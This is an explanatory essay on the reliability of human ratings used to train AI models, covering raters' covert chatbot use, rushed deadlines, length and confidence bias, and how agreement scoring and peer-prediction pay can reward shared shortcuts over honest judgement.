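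In testing, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and misjudged none of the 124 completed by people. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) had also reported 100% accuracy in the company's internal tests. But the 125 surveys came from only five agents, including one that Prolific built, and someone who earns money from automated answers has a reason to build an agent that behaves differently from those tested. The study also recruited participants with high approval ratings, whose earlier work had satisfied the platforms' customers.

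*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 preprint, reported a much more worrying result using different tests. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share of agents would be about 4% on the best platform and 40% on the worst. People working at home might be distracted and fail more often than people tested in person, which would make these estimates too high. Any agents that passed the tests would make them too low.

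### Evidence from AI training projects

Raters for AI developers work under different conditions from survey participants. Their contracts may forbid chatbots, software may monitor their screens, and a project may provide most of their income, all of which should discourage chatbot use. But they often have long writing tasks with tight target times, and a chatbot saves more effort on these than on a short survey.

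Cox's September 2026 report for 404 Media shows that some raters use chatbots to do their work. Cox interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI projects, and two said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One of the three said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Contractors also post examples in Slack advice channels and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

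Another contractor admitted using AI and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said the job had brought no joy or sense of contributing to society.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that it hires experts for their judgement, invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The company and the contractors both describe people using chatbots and losing their places for it, but neither says how many.

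Even a full list of removals wouldn't reveal how many raters use chatbots, because the number depends on two unknowns:

removals = number of raters × share who use a chatbot × share of those who get caught

If a project with 10,000 raters removes 100 of them for using AI, it could be that 2% use chatbots and the vendor catches half of them, or that 20% do and the vendor catches one in twenty. Both estimates assume that every removal is justified, which is doubtful when reviewers judge by writing style.

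A worker whom *New Scientist* calls Alice told the magazine in July 2026 that she feels "not in the slightest" guilty about using ChatGPT for training tasks, according to parts of the article reposted in an online forum thread started by Infrapink. She tells the chatbot to avoid giveaways such as too many dashes, and believes that "it's only the sloppiest of users that get caught". If she is right, the number of workers removed for using chatbots is far lower than the number who use them, but someone who has never been caught is not well placed to know how many others have been.

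The magazine also spoke to a worker it calls Bob, who admitted using AI on tasks for Outlier and later had the job of catching others who did. Outlier ran a program called Hubstaff that took screenshots at random intervals, and Bob searched these for signs of a chatbot. He said management wavered between tolerating AI use and banning it. A rater who regularly used a chatbot could therefore have broken the rules one month but not the next, so the rate of chatbot use at Outlier wouldn't have shown how often raters broke the rules.

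These interviews show that some raters on commercial AI training projects hand their work to chatbots, but not how often. The figure of a third comes from people who summarised medical abstracts in 2023 with no rule against using chatbots, so the rate among raters writing rubrics at Mercor today could be higher or lower.

### When the answer is a click

There is no good reason to expect raters to use chatbots for preference labels at the same rate as for writing. A preference label contains no text for a classifier to examine, so a chatbot's choice looks the same as a rater's own. Her employer might notice her copying the two answers into another window, but she could photograph the screen with her phone instead. Some projects also ask for a written critique, which might contain traces of a chatbot. But a rater can choose for herself and have a chatbot write the reasons, or let the chatbot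 choose and write the reasons herself.

Comparing her choices with a chatbot's wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose careful raters agree with a particular chatbot on 70% of comparisons. A rater who lets it decide three comparisons in ten, and judges the others herself, would agree with it on 79%:

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.79

An honest rater whose tastes happen to be close to the chatbot's could easily reach the same figure.

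Raters also have different incentives to use a chatbot for summaries and for comparisons. Writing a summary takes several minutes, and a chatbot removes most of that work. For comparisons, clicking at random is faster than consulting a chatbot. A rater has more reason to consult one if she expects someone to check her answers, because random clicks would get about half of the easy comparisons wrong and a good chatbot would get most of them right.

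*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an MIT experiment on how seeing an AI's answer first can affect annotators' labels. The researchers recruited 410 annotators on Prolific and preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions before collecting the data. In the main part, annotators read 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

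Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, and whether the form mentioned AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Anyone using agreement between annotators to judge quality would have seen a large improvement, but much of it came from showing everyone the same suggestions.

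The suggestions didn't save time, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Annotators working unaided spent 54 seconds on each quotation, while those who saw GPT-4's themes spent between 66 and 79, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain the difference. The annotators who saw suggestions seem to have kept reading the text, since they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group. They also felt more confident in their work. An annotator can apparently read the text, consider the suggestion in good faith, and still give the AI's answer far more often than she would have alone.

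Schroeder and colleagues supplied the suggestions openly, so none of these annotators was cheating, and they were choosing themes for quotations rather than comparing two chatbot answers. A rater who secretly consults a chatbot has chosen to do so, often to save time, and might accept its opinion with less thought. The researchers suggest that annotators who are paid differently could approve suggestions more quickly than theirs did.

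The shift was large enough to change what the data appeared to show. Unaided annotators marked only four of the 200 quotations as cases of people basing their vaccine decisions on data, which made it the rarest of the personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list marked 19. The researchers also graded the same set of GPT-4 answers against both groups' labels, on a standard score where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

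## What shortcuts do raters take when speed is rewarded?

Even without a chatbot, raters can save time by reading less of each answer, not checking its facts, or giving the same response repeatedly. The temptation to do this depends on how long they have for each task, and some of the best-documented deadlines come from work on Google's AI products.

### How little time raters get

In a July 2023 Bloomberg report, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), six contract workers described rating answers from Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini chatbot. The report also drew on documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. One example in the instructions concerned the right dose of a blood-pressure drug. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the vendor Appen, had warned the US Congress that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous"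 product. He told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time.

Google disputed that and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone, and that ratings didn't directly affect its models' output. Appen did not respond.

Two years later, workers at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, described time limits that were longer but shrinking. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation, which drew on ten current and former employees. Rachael Sawyer had ten minutes for each of the dozens of tasks she did in a day. Rebecca Jackson-Artis said managers first told her to put quality ahead of quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers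 done". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is true, careless ratings could mislead Google about which version of a model is better.

A third GlobalLogic rater had 30 minutes per task to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, until the limit was cut to 15. If a task has two such answers, reading both once takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute. The time left for checking and deciding therefore fell from 26 minutes to 11, a reduction of more than half.

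*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, suggests that such complaints extend well beyond these two contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 US data workers employed by 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of the workers. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt it was often too short for accurate work. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

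In the interviews, a worker for the vendor Telus described getting five minutes' pay to check a YouTube video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasted three hours and the check took longer. A former Outlier worker described five-minute tasks that involved reading, grading and commenting on something as long as an essay.

The rising targets at the two Indian annotation centres weren't unusual. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) reports interviews with 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images and video for the car industry. Their employers commonly raised the daily target as soon as annotators could meet it, a practice the researchers call the "ever-increasing target rate". Annotators who skimmed to meet one target might therefore have to skim more to meet the next.

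### Answers that are good enough

When a task demands more thought than people want to give it, they may take shortcuts that survey researchers call satisficing. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1956 as settling for a satisfactory choice instead of looking for the best one. Jon Krosnick later applied the idea to surveys, as recounted by Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) in *Cascading Biases*. A respondent who satisfices might agree with every statement, pick the same answer several times in a row, or choose at random. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) describes a more extreme form, careless responding, in which people may ignore the content altogether.

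A rater comparing two answers about a drug could look up the correct dose. If she is satisficing, she might decide that both doses sound plausible and choose the clearer answer. People do this when they are tired or bored, even if nobody is timing them. Satisficing becomes gaming when a rater does it to finish more tasks or stay under a target time.

### Judging by length, layout and tone

The quickest way to choose between two answers is by how they look. A rater can see which one is longer, or has neater headings and bullet points, without reading them. She can judge which one sounds more confident after a sentence or two. Relying on any of these cues can save her several minutes on a long comparison.

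The cues can also favor different answers. On the question about South Africa's president, a rater who judged by length would have chosen the right answer, while one who judged by confidence would have chosen the wrong one, "Jacob Zuma".

Choosing answers by length leaves a pattern in a rater's choices, but it can be hard to detect. Suppose careful raters prefer the longer answer in 60% of comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, a careful rater would usually choose it between 50 and 70 times, and a rater who looked only at length would choose it every time. But a rater who used length for a quarter of her comparisons and read the rest carefully would choose it about 70 times. That is still within the careful raters' range, and a careful rater who values thorough answers might choose it just as often.

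Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers on Prolific marked each text for factual errors and other faults, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

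The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the assertive texts. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks weren't fully neutral.

A separate group of crowdworkers scored the texts for overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Some of that may be because better answers also tend to sound more confident. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

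Inattention doesn't fully explain these results. In that earlier experiment, the researchers mixed in answers written for a different prompt, and annotators rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But anyone can spot an off-topic answer in seconds, so passing this check doesn't show that annotators looked up any facts. The experiment shows that a confident tone can mislead people who are paying some attention. Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the time available, so we can't tell from their results how much worse a three-minute deadline would make the problem.

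*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. The list reflects expert opinion rather than new measurements.

### Leaving facts unchecked and skipping hard tasks

Skipping fact-checking may save raters more time than any other shortcut, because checking a fact means finding a source, reading it and comparing it with the answer. It is also very hard to detect. A rater who correctly guesses that an answer is accurate gives the same label as someone who spent ten minutes checking, and a wrong guess goes unnoticed until someone else checks the answer. A project can ask raters to cite their sources, but that takes up more of their already limited time.

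Sometimes the instructions allow raters to leave facts unchecked. In its guidelines for Bard, Google told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search". For judging helpfulness, it told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". A sample answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong release year for his film *Moonwalker*, 1983 instead of 1988, and Google treated this as a minor flaw.

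Another way to stay within the time limit is to avoid slow tasks. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% of respondents said that short time estimates led them to skip tasks or pass them to someone else at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week. Software can easily record skipped tasks, and skipping adds no wrong labels to the data. But the hardest material gets fewer labels, as happened when annotators in India skipped products they couldn't identify.

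The Guardian article cites reporting that in December 2024 Google told contractors working on Gemini they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. This keeps difficult prompts in the data. But a rater who can't follow an answer about astrophysics can judge little except the writing, so she probably relies more on tone and layout.

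### Clicking the same place every time

A rater can avoid reading altogether by always choosing the left answer or by giving everything a 4 out of 5. If the software randomizes the order of the two answers, careful raters should choose each side about half the time, so a habit of clicking left is much easier to spot than a habit of choosing the longer answer. Over 200 comparisons, a careful rater would usually pick the left answer between 86 and 114 times. A rater who clicked left without reading on a third of them would pick it about 133 times. She could hide the habit by alternating sides, which takes no more effort.

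Asking people to judge the same pair again is another check, but the results are hard to interpret. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated some comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first called one answer only slightly better. A rater who clicked left or right at random would match her earlier choices about half the time, while one who always clicked left would match every time unless the software had swapped the two answers.

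Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater in the PRISM dataset had scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rater scored an answer that merely repeated the user's prompt 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, and the researchers suspect that the rater hadn't read carefully when giving the 47. They classed this as apparent confusion about the task, a category that covered only four of the 44 inconsistent ratings they examined. They attributed 25 to raters having no real preference, and noted that raters who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings.

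Raters who label items without reading them can visibly damage a dataset. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), workers on Mechanical Turk labelled Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement on the first two batches of 1,000 posts was 0.746 and 0.710, below the roughly 0.80 the researchers had expected. After checking the labels, they concluded that several of the most prolific workers were either labelling at random or following a fixed strategy without reading. When the researchers removed these workers and had the posts relabelled, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. All the workers had met the usual requirements of at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. The researchers blame employers who approve bad work because they fear poor reviews from workers.

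Part of the improvement was automatic, because the researchers identified bad workers by how rarely they agreed with the majority. That method could also have missed workers who labelled every post "neither", because most posts expressed no view on Brexit.

### Writing to a template

Raters who write text can save time by reusing a formula. The best evidence comes from older datasets for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build them, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false.

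In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to guess which of the three types a written sentence was, without showing it the original sentence. That should have been impossible, since whether one sentence follows from another depends on both. But the classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset where always guessing the most common type would have scored 34%, and about 53% of the time on a more varied dataset.

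The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a false sentence, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats were common in false sentences, probably because many of the original photo captions described dogs. To write a true sentence, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or purpose.

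Gururangan and colleagues suggest that SNLI workers used formulas to write quickly, but had no timing data to test this. Workers may also have thought the researchers wanted such sentences. The instructions gave an example in which two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and both words became typical of the true sentences workers wrote.

Each sentence could still be correct. As with the chatbot-written summaries, the collection as a whole did the harm, which appeared when researchers used it to test AI. Three of the leading models of the time scored between 85% and 87% on the full SNLI test. On the questions that the simple classifier had got wrong, they scored between 69% and 73%, so the full test had made them look better at inference than they were. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites research that found a similar problem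 in six of ten such datasets, where a model that saw only the written sentence did better than always guessing the most common type.

Malaviya and colleagues looked for similar habits in individual writers. They paid 73 workers on Mechanical Turk to write 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and recorded each writer's time and keystrokes. They also measured how often each writer copied from the passage, reused her own wording or put the correct answer first. Writers who showed more of these habits tended to do worse on a test made of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

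For each habit, the researchers then trained models on questions from the third of writers who showed it most strongly and tested them on everyone else's questions. Models trained on the heaviest copiers' questions answered 83.8% correctly, compared with 86.9% for models trained on questions from a random group of writers. Reusing one's own wording made no clear difference, with scores of 86.9% and 86.6%. Malaviya and colleagues point out that a writer may repeat a format because it works. The training sets had only a few hundred questions, so differences of one or two points mean little.

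Raters who write rubrics can also reuse text. A rater could paste "the answer is clear and well organised" into every checklist, and it would nearly always be a reasonable criterion. Someone comparing her checklists would notice the repetition, but they would also find it in the work of a careful writer who used the client's template.

### What a stopwatch can show

Response times expose the crudest of these shortcuts. Nobody reads two 500-word answers in 20 seconds, which would require reading 3,000 words a minute. Longer times are harder to interpret, because an expert and a skimmer can take the same time, and any rater may decide quickly when one answer is plainly better.

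Timing can reveal little about preference labels, as in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four of 227 annotators. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, found that annotators took longer over longer texts, with a typical correlation of 0.47. But the time they took was almost unrelated to how far the four annotators agreed, with a correlation of −0.05. A stronger relationship would have been likely if speed had reliably signalled either an obvious choice or careless work, though the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

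Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models that treated faster choices as stronger preferences. These models scored 47.2% on a standard benchmark, about the same as models trained with randomly assigned strengths (47.7%). Models that ignored strength scored 52.6%. The researchers suggest that some fast annotators may have been doing poor work, in which case the method would have counted their quick choices as strong preferences. The clock also ran while annotators answered other questions and wrote justifications, so cleaner timing data might be more useful.

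*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) is more optimistic and recommends that developers routinely record response times. It relies on a model from psychology in which people gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead, so close decisions take longer. Under that model, response times help recover the average preference of a mixed group. But the model assumes that people weigh the options. A developer who applied it to raters on a tight deadline could give the most weight to those who hadn't read the answers, because their quick choices would look like strong preferences.

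A slow rater isn't necessarily a careful one either. She may have left the timer running, and when Schroeder and colleagues showed annotators an AI's suggestions, the annotators adopted many of them without working any faster. Comparing a rater with herself might be more informative than comparing her with others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes checking whether one person's labels shift as her working conditions change. If her preference for longer answers grew whenever a vendor shortened the timer, that would be much better evidence of rushing than a low average time.

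There is some evidence that fast work lowers quality, but also that quick judgements are often right. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, models trained on questions from the fastest writers scored 84.3%, compared with 87.4% for models trained on questions from a random group. Yet a writer's speed was only weakly related to whether her questions could be answered by crude tricks, such as ignoring the passage. One of the researchers saw each passage for only 30 seconds and still answered 80% of the questions correctly, where guessing would have got 25%. This may be as much because the questions were easy as because skimming works well, even though the workers had been asked to write hard ones.

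A developer might get more accurate labels by combining several quick judgements than by buying one slower one. Suppose a rater chooses the better answer 75% of the time after one minute and 80% of the time after four. If three raters spend a minute each and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, in three minutes of total work instead of four. But if all three have time only to notice which answer sounds more confident, they will tend to be wrong about the same comparisons, and the majority will be little better than any one of them.

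## What happens when raters are scored on agreement?

A vendor that checks raters against one another can mistake a shared shortcut for good work. Vendors and developers still rely on this check because nobody knows the right choice in advance for most comparisons between chatbot answers. Someone would have to study each pair to decide, while counting matches is easy.

The check works well against people who click at random. Suppose careful raters each choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of comparisons, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Someone who clicks at random will agree with anybody about half the time. After a few hundred shared comparisons, a vendor could easily tell the two kinds of rater apart. The check is much less useful when raters' mistakes aren't independent, or when raters know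 that agreement affects their pay.

### From hiring to daily pay

OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. It hired about 40 through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the selection process. The researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content, then measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. They did the same with comparisons of model answers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but looked for roughly 75% agreement on both checks and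 a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing.

A candidate could score below 75% because she was careless or because she had different views about what is offensive, and the score wouldn't show which. This mattered less to OpenAI because its researchers wanted people who judged as they did. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes their statement that they were "aligning to our preferences" and contrasts this with Anthropic's approach. In research published the same year as OpenAI's, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It didn't filter workers by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

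OpenAI used agreement to decide whom to hire. On some platforms, agreement also affects whether people keep working from one day to the next. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) reports that the three platforms it studied, all used by workers in Venezuela, scored workers automatically in the same ways. The software repeated items to check whether a worker answered consistently, compared answers with existing labels, and compared them with other workers' answers, treating the most common one as correct. The evidence for this last check comes from workers' accounts and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk, not from the platforms' own documents.

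Two of the platforms displayed an accuracy score at the top of the screen. Workers said low scores often got them banned from tasks, and a permanent ban could cost them money they had already earned. One worker, Juan, said his platform expelled him despite his high accuracy, and he never found out why. Most of these workers made between $15 and $60 a week, far more than the Venezuelan minimum wage, so they had good reason to protect their scores.

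### Why the honest answer can pay less

In a hypothetical scheme, a vendor pays a rater 10 cents whenever her choice matches that of another rater picked at random. On one comparison, 70% of raters will choose answer A at first glance because it is longer and more confidently worded. One rater checks both answers and is sure that B is better, because A gives the wrong dose of a drug. Reporting A would give her a 70% chance of a match, worth 7 cents on average, while reporting B would give her a 30% chance, worth 3 cents.

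Reporting what she found therefore costs her 4 cents, and looking up the dose took time. She could have earned the same 7 cents by choosing A without reading, so she has little reason to check on the next comparison.

Asking more people makes this worse. If the vendor pays her for matching the majority of five other raters instead of just one, her chance of reward is 0.84 if she answers A and 0.16 if she answers B. The larger panel measures most people's first impression more reliably, but in this case that impression is wrong.

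Enough careful colleagues would reverse the incentive. Let c be the share of other raters who read properly and report B, while the rest go by first impressions. The chance that a randomly chosen peer picked B is then

c + 0.3 × (1 − c)

B's chance of a match is more than one half once c, the share of the other raters who read carefully, exceeds about 0.29. If a third of them read carefully, the honest report of B pays slightly better. If only a tenth do, B has a 37% chance of a match, and careful raters lose money by reporting it. A new rater may not know how many of her teammates read carefully, but she can see which answer looks more popular.

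### Perfect agreement without reading

Researchers usually correct agreement for chance. The standard correction for a pair of raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the two raters agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree on everything. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels and rating scales.

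Suppose two raters always choose the longer answer, and the software puts it on the left in half of the comparisons. They agree on every item, so observed agreement (p_o) is 1. Each picks the left answer half the time, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.5 and kappa is 1, the highest possible value. Kappa would be 1 whether the longer answer was better in 60% of the comparisons, making 40% of their labels wrong, or in only 10%, making 90% wrong.

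The two careful raters, who each choose correctly 80% of the time, agree on 68% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.36. A vendor that kept the pair with the higher kappa would dismiss them, even though they make half as many errors as the other pair.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement exposes raters who nearly always click on the left. They agree often, but the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is almost as high as the observed agreement (p_o), so kappa stays near zero. The correction doesn't expose a shared shortcut based on the answers themselves, because the raters' choices vary from item to item as real judgements would. Showing everyone the same AI suggestions has a similar effect, as in the MIT experiment where GPT-4's themes greatly increased agreement among annotators.

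### Guessing what the client wants

Annotators can also score well by working out whose opinion counts. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe seeing this at an annotation company in Buenos Aires in 2019. A large local business had given the same trial task to several such companies and planned to hire the one that did best. The annotators had to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station and, unusually, invent the vehicle categories themselves. They were soon asking whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category.

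Several of them worried that they didn't know what the client expected. Nati, the company's quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered feeling certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it and she decided she had been wrong all along.

At this company and a second one in Bulgaria, staff mostly settled doubtful cases by asking someone senior, not by discussing them or comparing their labels. In Buenos Aires, a question could pass from the annotator to a reviewer, a team leader, the quality department and finally the client. This isn't dishonest, since a business that wants its vehicles counted can choose its own categories, and guessing them well is part of the service. But a client may be paying to learn something it doesn't know, such as which of two answers ordinary people find more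 helpful. If the raters guess what the client thinks, it gets their guess at its own opinion instead.

Miceli and Posada found the same deference written into task instructions. They analysed 210 instruction documents and concluded that an "accurate" response meant one that matched what the client believed. One document included the line "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning that anyone who gave low-quality judgements would be banned and not paid. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, said his clients wouldn't regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He expected them to mark his work as wrong if he followed his own judgement on such a post.

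Workers also helped one another conform by sharing guides in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. The guides translated the instructions into Spanish and explained how to keep a high accuracy score and avoid a ban. According to Miceli and Posada, they helped workers avoid diverging from the majority. Many of the workers knew little English, so a guide might have been their only way to do the task properly. But when two workers follow the same advice on a doubtful post, an agreement score counts one person's opinion twice.

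The two Latin American studies share some interviews, so they are not fully independent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence from nine months of fieldwork in China in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*. They argue that accuracy in this industry is partly a performance for clients, and that making ambiguous material look certain takes a great deal of hidden work.

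*Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on this fieldwork, describes the targets in more detail. The lead author spent nine weeks as an intern at an annotation centre. Clients typically required more than 95% accuracy. A worker called Zimo mentioned targets of 98% and 99%, and said, "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." Reviewers, quality inspectors and the client's own staff checked the work in turn, and any of them could reject it. Penalties included lost pay, suspension and unpaid retraining. Workers also tended to defer to machine output, which people often treated as the likely right answer.

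Such high targets leave little room for honest doubt. Suppose an annotator and a reviewer agree on every clear case, but each is equally likely to go either way on a doubtful one. If 10% of the items are doubtful, they will disagree on half of those and agree on 95% of all items. They can reach 98% only if no more than 4% of the items are doubtful. If more are doubtful, the annotator has to learn how the reviewer decides those cases to meet the target. The client then receives data that looks much clearer than the material it came from.

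Observation and interviews can show how people adapt to a score, but not how many labels change as a result. To count those labels, researchers need to know what each person really saw before she answered.

### A payment rule with two stable outcomes

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. The rules rely on a rater's own opinion being a clue to other people's. If she finds an answer helpful, others are more likely to have found it helpful too. So when her pay depends on their reports, and they report honestly, her best strategy can be to report honestly too.

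*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a game on Mechanical Turk. In the game, children visit a house on Halloween that is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, while in the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown then pays her based on what she and the others claim to have received. The sweet represents a rater's private opinion.

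Under one of the rules, a player earns $1.50 for a claim that matches another player's and $0.10 for one that doesn't. A player who receives a gummy bear can infer that the house probably has a lot of them, and that another player has a 66% chance of holding one too. If the others are honest, she can expect $1.03 for telling the truth and $0.57 for lying. For a player with M&M's, the figures are $0.92 and $0.68. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by lying while the others tell the truth.

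But if the other players say "gummy bear" whatever they receive, matching them earns $1.50 every time, while truthfully claiming M&M's earns $0.10. No one can gain by becoming honest alone, so this is an equilibrium too. The claims no longer contain any information about the sweets, yet players earn more than the $0.98 they average when everyone is honest. The clown can't pay more for honesty, because he hears the claims but doesn't see the sweets. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium under such rules.

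Gao and colleagues tested four peer-prediction rules and, for comparison, a flat payment. They analysed 824 games, most of them 20 rounds long. Players received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average score. In the peer-prediction games, players couldn't talk to one another but could see a summary of everyone's claims from earlier rounds.

| Payment rule | Expected score if everyone is honest | Score if everyone always makes the same claim | What players did |
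|---|---|---|---|
| Three players; matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended on "always M&M's", about 5% on honesty |
| Three players; both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended on "always gummy bears", under 4% on honesty |
| Four players; any one player can gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended on honesty; over half of players used a nearly random strategy |
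| Four players; unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended on honesty; under 2% ended on "always M&M's" |
| One player; flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The second rule shows how a slight preference can become a convention. "Always M&M's" and "always gummy bears" paid the same, but players favoured gummy bears, which made up 55% of the sweets. Some wrote afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears once they noticed this. Similarly, if honest raters prefer the longer answer slightly more often than not, paying them to match each other could lead them to always choose it.

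The researchers wrote the two four-player rules to discourage unanimous claims. The rules did that, but they didn't make players honest. A game counted as honest only if every player in it was. That is a demanding test, but even counted individually, only 16% to 20% of players were honest throughout under these rules, compared with two-thirds of those on flat pay.

The comparison probably makes flat pay look better than it would for raters. Players on flat pay also played alone and saw no one else's claims, so payment wasn't the only difference. More importantly, telling the truth took no effort, because a player only had to look at her sweet. A rater has to read two long answers before forming an opinion, and a flat wage gives her no extra reason to read them. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit work where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. The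 story also made it clear to players that they were free to misreport, which few employers would tell their raters.

Peer prediction has had some success elsewhere. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a peer prediction rule rewarded candour. Computer scientists have since designed rules that make uninformative agreement less profitable, including some meant to catch chatbot use.

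### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some researchers object to scoring agreement even when nobody games it. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published at seven academic conferences between 2020 and 2025 for *The Consensus Trap*, and argue that developers too often treat disagreement as error when it is information about how people differ. One study they cite found that annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. In another, changing the mix of people on a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. A majority vote hides such differences, and an agreement score may penalise raters whose answers differ from the majority's.

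Munir and colleagues also connect agreement to pay, describing workers who suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants because they fear not being paid. This is close to what Gonzalo described.

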